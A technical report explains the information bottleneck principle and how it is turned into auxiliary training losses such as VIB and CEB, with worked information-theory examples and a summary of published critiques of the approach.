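# The information bottleneck principle as a justification for auxiliary training objectives

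## What is the information bottleneck principle?

The information bottleneck (IB) principle is a rule from information theory for judging a summary of data. Given an input and a target to predict from it, the best summary keeps the information in the input that helps predict the target and drops the rest. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed the rule for problems such as speech recognition and language processing. Since 2015, machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks, where the summary consists of the values that an inner layer computes. They also cite it to justify adding terms to the loss, the number that training minimizes.

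### Auxiliary objectives

An extra term of this kind is an auxiliary objective. The network trains on

L = L_main + λ·L_aux,

where L_main measures error on the task that matters, L_aux measures something else, and λ sets the weight of the second against the first. Nobody wants a low L_aux for its own sake. Engineers add it because driving it down changes the network's inner values, and they hope that the change helps the main task.

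A language model, for example, learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) of a text. Some developers add a second output, called a head, that predicts tokens further ahead, and remove it when training ends. The finished model still predicts the next token, but with different weights than it would otherwise have had. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) compared several such schemes in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. On Countdown, a planning task, the ordinary model solved 46.4% of held-out problems, while models that had also learned to predict later tokens solved between 47.8% and 58.9%. On a suite of 22 general language benchmarks, the ordinary model scored highest, averaging 40.4 against 35.8 to 39.9 for the others. A variant whose head predicts the model's own later hidden states rather than tokens kept most of the planning gain and roughly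 matched the ordinary model on the general suite.

So the same extra term can help with planning and hurt elsewhere, and a small change in what it trains the model to do can remove most of the harm. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, likewise found inconsistent gains from multi-token prediction, and attributed this to the difficulty of predicting distant tokens exactly. Testing each candidate term takes a full training run, which is the main reason to want a theory. *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression* (2026) formalizes the question of when auxiliary data lowers the expected error on the main task. Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026), in *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, write that the mechanisms behind the improvement "remain poorly understood". The IB principle is one candidate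 for such a theory. It implies that a term should help if it moves the inner representation towards keeping information about the label and little else.

### Entropy, mutual information and their rules

Entropy, H(X), is the average uncertainty about X before anyone looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and three fair coins have 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

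Write H(A|B) for the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B).

Suppose a channel transmits a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and flips it 10% of the time. Seeing the output reduces the receiver's uncertainty about the input from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the mutual information between input and output is 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

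Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C) = H(A|C) − H(A|B,C), is how much someone who already knows C learns about A from B. If X is three fair bits, Z is a full copy of X, and C is the first bit, then someone who knows C has two bits left to learn and gets both from Z, so I(X;Z|C) = 2. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two independent fair bits share no information, but someone who knows whether they match can work out either bit from the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1.

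The data processing inequality concerns what happens when one variable is computed from another. Let Y be the label, X the input and Z a representation that depends on Y only through X. Information theorists write this as Y → X → Z and call it a Markov chain. Then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing can lose label information and cannot add any. If the bit from the noisy channel goes through a second channel of the same kind, the chance of a net flip rises to 18% and the information about the original bit falls from 0.531 to 0.320. Under the same chain there is also an exact accounting identity:

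I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

Whatever Z holds about the input either concerns the label or is superfluous, and the second term on the right measures the superfluous part.

Reversibly recoding a variable doesn't change its mutual information with any other variable. If the pixels of a photograph of a cat are scrambled by a fixed rule, the result carries just as much information about the cat, though a simple classifier would get little from it. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) use this invariance to treat a whole layer as one variable and ignore what single neurons encode. They also acknowledge that, as a result, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple deterministic function from a very complicated one.

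### A short description and a useful one

Tishby and his colleagues approached the problem through lossy compression. A transcript of a speech has orders of magnitude less entropy than the sound wave, yet keeps every word. To compress speech that far, an engineer must first define what counts as a loss. In rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of lossy compression, the engineer starts with a distortion function d(x,z), the harm done by representing x as z, and finds the smallest I(X;Z) that keeps the average harm below some level. The theory does not supply d, and for speech nobody knows the right one. Tishby and his colleagues point out that choosing d arbitrarily amounts to choosing the relevant features arbitrarily.

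Their way out was to let a second variable decide what is relevant. If the task is speech recognition, Y is the transcript; if the task is to identify the speaker, Y is a name, and different parts of the same recording matter. The encoder, a possibly random rule p(z|x) that turns inputs into representations, should then minimise

−I(Z;Y) + β·I(X;Z).

The first term falls as Z becomes more useful for predicting Y. The second rises with the length of the description, which is the number of bits Z keeps about the input. The weight β sets the tradeoff between them, so keeping one more bit about the input lowers the objective only if it adds more than β bits about the label. At β = 0 the length of the description doesn't matter, and no Z does better than a full copy of the input. When β is large enough, the best Z is a constant, which carries no information about the input or the label.

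The original paper puts the multiplier on I(Z;Y), as I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), so a large β there means little compression. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) puts it on I(X;Z) instead, and this report follows that convention.

The best encoder satisfies

p(z|x) ∝ p(z)·exp(−KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z)] / β),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Two inputs with the same label probabilities therefore get the same encoding, however different they look. The divergence sits exactly where rate-distortion theory puts d, and nobody had to choose it; it comes out of the minimisation. Its average is I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the label information that Z has lost. The equation is only an implicit solution, since p(y|z) itself depends on the encoder. Tishby and colleagues solve it by iteration, given the joint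 distribution of X and Y.

Why measure both sides in mutual information at all? *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) remarks that the original choice seems to rest on intuition more than on a well-posed problem, and that a justification from coding theory came later. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, go through that justification. An encoder sees X, a noisy view of a source Y, and sends a compressed message. A decoder replies with a probability for each possible Y and pays log(1/q), where q is the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest message rate for a given average payment is exactly the IB trade-off. (They also trace the same optimisation problem, in slightly different form, to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner.)

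The label side of the trade-off carries over directly to machine learning, because it corresponds to the cross-entropy loss on which most classifiers train. The penalty on I(X;Z) carries over less easily. It makes sense when someone has to store or transmit Z, but a classifier normally doesn't send its internal values anywhere, so the penalty needs another justification.

Statisticians had already described the same aim in terms of sufficiency. A representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information the input contains about the label, I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The input itself is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone does not require any compression. A minimal sufficient representation is a sufficient one with the smallest possible I(X;Z). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe IB as a relaxation of this ideal, because the encoder may be random and may give up some label information in return for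 a shorter description. However, according to *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019), the theorem linking IB to minimal sufficiency holds in only one direction when inputs are continuous, so minimising the IB objective then has no formal connection to finding minimal sufficient statistics.

### A worked example

Let X be three fair bits and let the label Y be the first of them. We can compare four representations at β = 0.5, where a lower objective is better.

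| Representation Z | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Superfluous, I(X;Z∣Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of all three bits | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.5 |
| First bit only | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| First bit, flipped 10% of the time | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | −0.266 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first bit scores best and is the minimal sufficient representation. The copy of the input is also sufficient, but it carries two useless bits, and at this compression weight it scores worse than a representation that carries no information. The noisy bit contains nothing superfluous but lacks 0.469 bits of information about the label.

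Changing β makes little difference here. The clean bit scores −(1 − β) and the noisy one −0.531(1 − β), so the clean bit is better for every β strictly between 0 and 1. At β = 0 it ties with the copy, and at β = 1 with the noisy bit and the constant. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, prove the general version. Whenever the input fixes the label, Z = Y is optimal for all β from 0 to 1, so varying β does not trace out a range of compromises. This covers most classification datasets, in which each input occurs once with one label, and they show that the result holds approximately when the label is nearly fixed. They also warn that a representation can be on the optimal frontier without being a good one. The noisy bit is an example, because no representation with 0.531 bits about this X can hold more than 0.531 bits about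 Y.

Once the label is noisy, the choice of β matters. Suppose Y is wrong one time in ten. The clean first bit now carries 0.531 bits about Y and scores −0.031 at β = 0.5. The noisy version of the bit carries 0.320 bits and scores −0.054, which is better because lower scores are better. At β = 0.2 the clean bit is better again, with −0.331 against −0.214.

At β = 0.5, the objective ranks the noisy bit above the clean one because the noisy bit carries less information about the input, even though its predictions are worse. A classifier that reads the clean bit gets the recorded label right 90% of the time, compared with 82% for one that reads the noisy bit. When the true distribution is known, the data processing inequality guarantees that discarding input never improves the best available prediction. If compression does raise a network's accuracy, it must be either because a finite training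 set leaves uncertainty about how labels behave outside it, or because compression affects how training goes.

### Layers as a chain

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, brought the idea to deep networks, and finite training sets were central to their case. They began with the observation that each layer of a feedforward network reads only the layer before it. The layers h₁, h₂ and so on therefore form a Markov chain that ends in the network's prediction Ŷ, and the data processing inequality applies at every step:

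I(X;Y) ≥ I(h₁;Y) ≥ I(h₂;Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Ŷ;Y).

When a layer drops information about the label, later layers cannot recover it. The same is true of information about the input. At best, a layer drops the input information that is irrelevant to the label and passes on the rest.

Each layer of a network can be plotted as a point on the information plane, with I(X;Z) on the horizontal axis and I(Z;Y) on the vertical. In the three-bit example, a first layer that copies the input is at (3, 1), and a second layer that keeps only the first bit is directly to its left, at (1, 1). A curve on the same plane marks the highest possible I(Z;Y) at each I(X;Z), and the gap between a layer and the curve shows how much information the layer wastes. The plane thus evaluates hidden layers, whereas an ordinary error measure only compares the network's output with the label. Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed a criterion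 for each layer that adds the information it takes from the previous layer to a weighted amount of the label information it loses.

They used earlier finite-sample bounds to argue that a network should discard information about its input. The more complex a representation is, the less reliably one can estimate from a sample of a given size how informative it is about the label. The raw input contains the most label information of any layer, but it is also the most complex. They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", where generalization means performance on data outside the training set. Inferring that compression is necessary from a bound that gets worse with complexity is a large step, and later theory has had to examine it.

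The paper ends by saying there is no reason to think that existing training algorithms reach the optimal point. It calls for new algorithms based on the IB conditions, without developing one, and suggests that layers with some randomness could get closer. It includes no experiments because, as Alemi and colleagues explain, the iterative algorithm from 1999 is infeasible for deep networks.

### Three claims under one name

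A paper that cites the information bottleneck to support an extra loss term may be relying on any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim is that compression is desirable because, among representations that predict the label equally well, those with less information about the input generalise better. Tishby and Zaslavsky take this position. The claim describes good representations but doesn't explain how a network learns them. A proof about generalisation or a comparison across many trained networks could settle it.

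Another claim is that ordinary training compresses a network's representation of its input, even when no term in the loss rewards compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported this for small networks in 2017. Later studies dispute how general the finding is, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) and *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) both recount. Evidence for this claim has to come from measuring I(X;Z) while a network learns.

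An engineer needs to know whether adding a compressing loss helps. Alemi and colleagues claimed that it does when they turned the IB objective into a loss that a deep network can train on. They reported better generalisation and more resistance to inputs altered to cause mistakes. Training the same network with and without the added loss tests this claim.

Some of these claims could be true while others are false, and they partly conflict. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found that the layers of their trained networks ended up on or very near the optimal curve. If that were true of networks in general, a compression penalty would add little, except perhaps by moving the layers to a different point on the curve. The case for a penalty is stronger if ordinary training leaves superfluous information in the representation, as Tishby and Zaslavsky had supposed two years earlier. A penalty could also help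 for reasons unrelated to compression, because it is usually imposed by adding noise to the representation, and noise has other effects.

The multi-token objective from the beginning of this section doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. Czinczoll and colleagues tested what a linear readout could recover from their models' hidden states, and found that the extra heads generally made later tokens easier to predict and the next token slightly harder. If Y is the next token, much of the information those heads add is superfluous by definition, and the principle does not justify adding it. The same information is relevant, and adding it is justified, if Y is the whole stretch of upcoming text. Tishby and colleagues left the choice of Y to whoever poses the problem, so whether the principle supports an auxiliary loss depends on that choice.

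## How is the principle turned into a training loss?

In the three-bit example, both halves of the IB objective took a line of arithmetic, because the example supplied every probability. Nobody has the probabilities for photographs. Working out I(Z;Y) requires p(y|z), the chance of each label given a representation, and that is an average over every input that could have produced z:

p(y|z) = ∫ p(y|x)·p(z|x)·p(x) dx / p(z).

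A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10²³⁶ values, and computing the formula requires the probability of each one. I(X;Z) is hard to compute for the same reason, since it depends on p(z), which is also an average over all inputs. Alemi and colleagues name two exceptions: discrete data, such as words to sort into clusters, and data in which all the variables are jointly Gaussian (they follow bell curves and depend on each other linearly). Goldfeld and Polyanskiy write that for more complicated distributions, solving the information bottleneck problem seems impossible even numerically, especially with only samples.

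Deep-learning researchers therefore minimise a quantity that they can estimate from samples and that is never below the IB objective. If training lowers this upper bound far enough, the objective must fall too. The standard bound is the variational information bottleneck (VIB) of Alemi and colleagues. "Variational" here means that an adjustable distribution replaces one that nobody can compute.

### The label term becomes cross-entropy

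The label term is I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z). No encoder can change H(Y), the entropy of the labels, so only H(Y|Z) matters, and this is the average of −log p(y|z). Alemi and colleagues replace the unavailable p(y|z) with a decoder q(y|z), a second network that reads z and outputs a probability for each label. Writing E for an average over the data and the encoder's noise,

E[−log q(y|z)] = H(Y|Z) + E KL[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)].

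The left side is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. A KL divergence is never negative, so H(Y) minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The gap between the bound and I(Z;Y) is the last term, the average KL divergence between the correct probabilities and the decoder's.

The noisy bit from the earlier example matches the label nine times in ten and carries 0.531 bits about it. A decoder that gives the indicated value a probability of 0.9 has a cross-entropy of 0.469 bits, so the bound equals the full 0.531 bits. An overconfident decoder that gives it 0.99 has a cross-entropy of 0.677 bits, which lowers the bound to 0.323. The representation is the same in both cases, so the 0.208-bit drop comes from the decoder.

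VIB drops H(Y) from the loss because it is constant. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) departs from the derivation by replacing H(Y) with the entropy of the decoder's predictions, which changes during training.

### The compression term becomes a distance to a fixed distribution

Information about the input is also an average divergence:

I(X;Z) = E KL[p(z|x) ‖ p(z)].

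It measures how far the representation of a single input typically lies from the representations of all inputs pooled together. If every input produces the same spread of values, the divergence is zero and Z carries no information about X. The pooled distribution p(z) is the part that nobody can compute, so Alemi and colleagues replace it with a distribution r(z) of their own choosing. This gives

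E KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)] = I(X;Z) + KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)],

which is an upper bound on I(X;Z). The slack is the distance between the pooled distribution and r. One could train r along with the network, but in practice people fix it, as *Exploring the Trade-Off in the Variational Information Bottleneck for Regression* notes. Alemi and colleagues used a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension.

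Adding the two bounds gives the VIB loss:

L_VIB = E[−log q(y|z)] + β·E KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)].

This has the form of a main loss plus an auxiliary objective. The cross-entropy is L_main, the divergence is L_aux, and β is the weight λ. Geiger and Fischer (2020), in *A Comparison of Variational Bounds for the Information Bottleneck Functional*, write out how far such a loss lies from the objective it stands for. With β on the compression term, their result reads

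L_VIB − H(Y) = [−I(Z;Y) + β·I(X;Z)] + E KL[p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)] + β·KL[p(z) ‖ r(z)].

The gap closes when the decoder matches the true label probabilities and r matches the true pooled distribution, a condition that *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* also gives. A large enough decoder can come close to matching the label probabilities. If r is fixed, however, the pooled distribution has to move towards r to close the gap, which constrains the representation in a way the IB objective does not.

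### How the loss becomes trainable

The encoder in VIB is a network that outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension of the representation Z. Z is then drawn at random from the Gaussian they define. Gradient descent requires calculating how the loss changes when the weights change slightly, and the random draw makes that difficult.

The reparameterisation trick, which Alemi and colleagues took from earlier work on generative models, moves the randomness outside the network. The program draws a number ε from a standard Gaussian and computes

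z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε.

For a given ε, z is now a smooth function of μ and σ, so the gradient can pass through it to the encoder's weights. In each training step, the encoder takes an image and outputs the means μ and standard deviations σ, the program draws the noise ε and computes z, and the decoder turns z into label probabilities. The loss is the decoder's cross-entropy plus β times the divergence. A single draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. In the main experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Z had 256 dimensions and the decoder was a single linear layer followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.

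When both distributions are Gaussian and r is standard, the divergence in each dimension has a closed form in nats:

KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. It is zero only at μ = 0 and σ = 1, and an encoder that outputs those values for every input conveys no information about the input. The penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, reaching 4.61 nats for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Training therefore favours a small σ only where the added precision reduces the cross-entropy by more than it increases the penalty multiplied by β. As β approaches zero, the weighted penalty disappears, and Alemi and colleagues observed that σ then tends towards zero and the network becomes nearly deterministic.

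The same formula shows how loose the bound can be. If the encoder outputs a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for every input, Z carries no information about X, but the penalty is still 0.818 nats. If the means instead vary across inputs, doubling every mean and standard deviation only changes the units of Z, so I(X;Z) stays the same. But for an input that had μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty rises from 0.818 to 2 nats. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) notes that VIB's penalty introduces a scale, which the IB objective lacks, and also encourages the distribution for each input to be spherically symmetric.

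Other researchers arrived at similar losses at about the same time. Achille and Soatto, for example, multiplied a network's inner values by noise instead of adding it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that if this noise randomly switches values on and off, the method becomes dropout, an older and widely used training technique. VIB is still used. *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation* (2026) adds it to the decoder of a robot controller, citing as one reason that VIB needs no separate network to estimate mutual information.

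### Penalising only the superfluous part

I(X;Z) counts all the information that Z holds about the input, including the part that concerns the label. A penalty on it therefore pulls against the label term. Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, proposed to penalise only the superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y). With the weight on the penalty, as Fischer and Alemi (2020) write it in *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, the conditional entropy bottleneck (CEB) minimises

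−I(Z;Y) + κ·I(X;Z|Y).

This is the IB objective in another form, because I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y). The two objectives rank representations identically when β = κ/(1 + κ), so κ = 1 corresponds to β = 0.5. In the three-bit example, setting κ = 1 doubles each of the earlier scores.

What differs is the value at which the penalty should end up. The ideal I(X;Z) is I(X;Y), the amount of label information in the input, and nobody knows this number for a real dataset. A reading of 12 bits could be far too many or just enough. The ideal I(X;Z|Y) is zero, whatever the dataset. Fischer emphasises that the CEB penalty measures in absolute terms how much further a representation could shrink without predicting any worse. (Zero superfluous information together with full label information may be out of reach if labels are noisy, but Fischer notes that common image datasets, with one label per image,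 allow a powerful model to get very close.)

The trainable version also differs from VIB. Fischer replaces the single distribution r(z) with a "backward encoder" b(z|y), which learns one distribution for each label:

L_CEB = E[−log q(y|z)] + κ·E KL[p(z|x) ‖ b(z|y)].

The slack in the penalty is the average distance between b(z|y) and the true distribution of representations within each class. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and the encoder outputs a mean of +1 for every member of one class and −1 for every member of the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The representation then contains information only about the class. The VIB penalty is still 0.818 nats per input, of which about 0.63 are label information and the rest is slack. The CEB penalty is zero if the backward encoder has learned the two clusters, because CEB pulls each input's representation towards the distribution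 for its own class instead of towards one distribution shared by all inputs.

### Substitutes for mutual information

Some researchers keep cross-entropy for the label term and estimate the compression term more directly. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a variational bound for one version of its penalty and a mutual-information estimator for the other. In *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks*, Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) use a simpler substitute, adding Gaussian noise to Z and penalizing Z's squared size.

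Yu, Yu and Príncipe (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Information Bottleneck with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional*, work from similarities between examples. For a batch of n examples, they fill an n × n matrix with the similarity of every pair, computed as exp(−distance²/2s²), where s sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. They divide the matrix by its trace (the sum of its diagonal), take the eigenvalues λᵢ, and define an entropy of order α:

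H_α = (1/(1 − α))·log₂ Σ λᵢ^α.

If all 100 examples in a batch have very different representations, each eigenvalue is 1/100 and the entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If all the representations coincide, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the entropy is 0. The joint entropy H_α(X,Z) is computed from the entry-by-entry product of the similarity matrices for X and Z. The quantity H_α(X) + H_α(Z) − H_α(X,Z) then replaces I(X;Z). This quantity has a usable gradient and does not require noise in the network.

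The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is another measure of dependence based on similarity functions, or kernels. Ma, Lewis and Kleijn (*The HSIC Bottleneck*, 2019) use it in place of mutual information and train networks without passing errors back from the output. They report results comparable to ordinary training on MNIST and two other small image datasets.

Both substitutes keep the IB principle's trade-off but replace mutual information with a measure of how representations are spread out in space. Mutual information depends only on whether the representations can be told apart.

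### Why varying β may not vary the compression

Even if someone could minimise the exact objective without these approximations, adjusting β would not make the representation gradually shorter and less informative when the input fixes the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved this result, mentioned in the previous section, and the three-bit example illustrates their reasoning.

Consider an encoder that passes on the first bit with probability a and otherwise outputs a blank. It carries a bits about the input, and all of them concern the label, so I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) = a. No representation can have more label information for the same I(X;Z), which means that these encoders lie on the optimal curve of the information plane. The curve climbs in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and from there it is flat, because the label has only one bit to give. On the sloping part the IB objective equals

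−a + βa = −(1 − β)·a.

This is linear in a, so the minimum is at one end of the range, except at β = 1, where every a gives the same value. Therefore, no β singles out the encoder that keeps half a bit.

As a fix, Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the compression term and minimising −I(Z;Y) + β·I(X;Z)². On the sloping part, where I(Z;Y) and I(X;Z) both equal a, this loss is −a + βa², which is lowest at a = 1/(2β).

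| β | Best a, IB objective | Best a, squared version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | any | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

They tested both versions on MNIST with a noisy two-unit bottleneck and an estimator of I(X;Z) instead of VIB's bound. With the IB objective they found only three kinds of solution: no compression when β was 0, ten compact clusters with one per digit, and a collapse into one cluster. The collapse came at β ≈ 0.45 rather than 1, which they attribute to practical details of the optimisation. The squared version gave ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. However, how it merged digits had little to do with their shapes. One run at β = 0.5 gave the digits 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight together, and other runs with the same β grouped them differently. The squared term makes it possible to set intermediate levels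 of compression with β, but the objective still doesn't determine which label information the encoder discards.

VIB behaves differently from the exact objective on the same dataset. Alemi and colleagues got their best results with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the bound on I(X;Z) varied with β and was roughly 10 to 100 bits. For any β in that range, the exact objective would give about 3.3 bits, the entropy of ten equally common digits. Either the bound was very loose, or the encoder kept much more information than the label contains. In both cases, the gradual control that β gives users of VIB comes from the approximations and the training process, since the exact objective provides none.

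If a network classifies every training example correctly, the data processing inequality implies that each of its layers must hold all the label information in the training set. Kolchinsky and colleagues conclude that the layers of such a network can differ in how much they compress the input but not in how much label information they retain. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported a trade-off between compression and label information across layers, but on an artificial task with noisy labels.

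Kolchinsky and colleagues do not treat this as a reason to abandon the method. The ordinary objective, with little tuning of β, is enough for someone who wants the corner of the curve, where the representation keeps all the label information and nothing else. Anyone who wants a different amount of compression, for generalisation or robustness, should use another objective, such as the squared one.

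### Infinite information and flat losses

The encoders so far have all contained noise, but after training, the layers of most neural networks always compute the same values for a given input. In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) analysed what the IB objective does in such a network. They assumed that the true data distribution is known, so that estimation errors could not explain any problems they found.

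If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;Z) is usually infinite. A real number has endless digits, and a function such as Z = 0.001·X preserves all of them, so anyone who knows Z exactly also knows X exactly. Amjad and Geiger prove that, for common activation functions such as tanh, the sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, and for inputs whose distribution has a continuous part, I(X;Z) is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. This holds even if a layer has far fewer units than the input. The objective is then infinite for nearly all networks, good and bad, so there is nothing to minimise. Amjad and Geiger stress that this is a different problem from the difficulty of computing the objective, which Alemi and colleagues set out to solve.

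With a finite training set, the information is finite but the loss is piecewise constant. If a network gives each of 60,000 distinct images a different representation, I(X;Z) is log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits, even if the representations differ only in the tenth decimal place. Changing the weights slightly moves the representations, but I(X;Z) changes only when images start or stop sharing exactly the same representation. The label term also changes only at these points. Amjad and Geiger plot an example with two ReLU units, where the information forms a staircase as one parameter varies. The gradient is zero on every step, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

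Anyone who reports a smoothly changing I(X;Z) for a noise-free network must therefore be measuring something else. Amjad and Geiger write that such an estimate reflects the estimator and the dataset more than the true mutual information. This problem affects both the claim that ordinary training compresses the representation Z and the design of losses.

### Invertible changes of the representation

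Even where the IB objective is finite and smooth, it doesn't change under invertible recoding, because mutual information doesn't, as the scrambled photograph in the previous section illustrated. Let Z be a copy of the three input bits, the first of which is the label. Let Z′ be the same except that its first entry is 1 if the first two bits differ and 0 if they match. Z′ determines the original bits, so both representations have 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label, and the objective is the same for both at every β. But a linear classifier can predict the label perfectly from Z and in at most three cases out of four from Z′.

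In one of Amjad and Geiger's examples with small networks, the objective gives the same score to two neurons that differ in how well they tolerate noise. The inputs have two coordinates. One class lies along the horizontal axis between 0 and 0.5, and the other lies along the vertical axis between 0.5 and 1. A neuron that adds the coordinates leaves no gap between the classes around 0.5. A neuron that uses only the vertical coordinate leaves a gap of about half a unit, so a little noise in the input does no harm.

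They list four properties that a representation for classification should have: informative about the label, compressed, decodable with a simple rule, and robust to small changes in the input. The IB objective covers the first two, and the examples show that these do not guarantee the other two.

### What made the trainable versions work

Yet researchers had reported good results from losses based on the principle. Amjad and Geiger went through these methods and found that each one departs from the IB objective in ways that repair the defects. They group the repairs by what changes:

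- The network can contain noise. Representations that differ only in the tenth decimal place then become indistinguishable, so I(X;Z) is finite and depends on the weights. Well-separated classes also survive noise better than interleaved ones, which rewards representations that are easy to decode.
- The calculation can round Z into bins (quantisation), or add noise to Z only when measuring information. Rounding makes the information finite, but on a finite dataset the loss is still a staircase.
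- The objective can include a decision rule, so that it scores the network's chosen label rather than its raw output. This enforces a simple rule, but leaves the compression term with almost nothing to do, because a choice among ten labels cannot carry more than 3.3 bits.
- A different quantity can replace mutual information altogether, as cross-entropy and the divergence from r do in VIB.

VIB combines several of these. Its noise keeps I(X;Z) finite, its penalty depends on the scale and position of the representations, and its cross-entropy is low only if the actual decoder can predict the label from Z. Amjad and Geiger conclude that the successes come from such changes and not from the IB principle. They recommend designing penalties directly for the desired properties, such as tight and well-separated clusters, rather than repairing the objective.

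The mathematics in this argument is sound, and it rules out the exact objective as a loss for noise-free networks. The conclusion about what caused the successes is less certain, because Amjad and Geiger based it on other people's experiments and ran no tests that separate the effect of noise from the effect of compression. In a noisy network, VIB's penalty is an upper bound on a finite I(X;Z), so compression could still be part of why VIB works. Two years later, Kirsch and colleagues still considered the question open.

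Two arguments answer the charge that measurements made with added noise or binning are meaningless. According to Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, networks with Gaussian noise added to every unit generalise about as well as noise-free ones and learn similar representations, so studying the noisy version can help explain the ordinary one. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) argues that a generalisation bound can use the mutual information of a binned or noisy copy of a network even when the original network's is infinite. But neither argument establishes which bin width or noise level an engineer should use, and the measured compression depends on that choice.

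Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, accept the criticism and change the definition of information. Mutual information counts everything that the best imaginable decoder could extract. They count only what a chosen family V of decoders, such as linear classifiers, can use:

I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − min over f in V of E[−log f(y|z)].

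For linear classifiers with probabilistic outputs, the plain copy Z from the example above has 1 bit of usable label information and the recoded Z′ has none. On this view, the cross-entropy in VIB is itself the right criterion rather than a stand-in for I(Z;Y).

Dubois and colleagues redefine compression in the same way. A representation is minimal if no decoder in the family can tell apart two inputs that have the same label. To train for this, they train extra decoders to predict random labels within each class, and reverse the gradient from these decoders to the encoder, so that the encoder learns to make the task impossible. They prove that if the input fixes the label and Z meets both of their conditions exactly, then any decoder in the family that minimises the training loss also reaches the lowest achievable loss on new data. The IB objective has no such guarantee for a restricted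 decoder. However, their method can be hard to optimise because the encoder and the extra decoders are trained against each other.

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) also reformulate the objective in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*. They write that theoretical ambiguities and the difficulty of accurate estimation have limited the principle's practical use. Their version is based on synergy, the information that features carry only in combination. The first two entries of Z′, for example, carry this kind of information about the label.

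In 2020, Geiger, one of the critics, and Fischer, the inventor of CEB, published the reply that bears most directly on auxiliary objectives. Experiments had favoured CEB over VIB, and Fischer had suggested that its bound might be tighter. Geiger and Fischer prove that neither bound is tighter in general. They also consider a restricted form of CEB, in which the decoder must follow from the backward encoder by Bayes' rule. The restriction cannot tighten the best achievable bound, yet the restricted form had classified more accurately than the unrestricted one in earlier experiments. Its higher accuracy therefore cannot be due to a closer approximation to the IB objective.

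They favour the explanation that the trainable losses have useful effects of their own. Many encoders are equivalent under the IB objective, and cross-entropy with a real decoder selects one whose label information is accessible in practice. They conclude that VIB and CEB are justified as losses without the IB principle. The choice of r can also affect what the loss penalises. A standard Gaussian, for example, treats the dimensions of Z as independent. If r has this property but is otherwise free to adapt, the VIB loss penalises statistical dependence between the dimensions as well as information about the input. The IB objective has no term for this dependence.

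## Which auxiliary objectives does the principle justify, and what does it predict about them?

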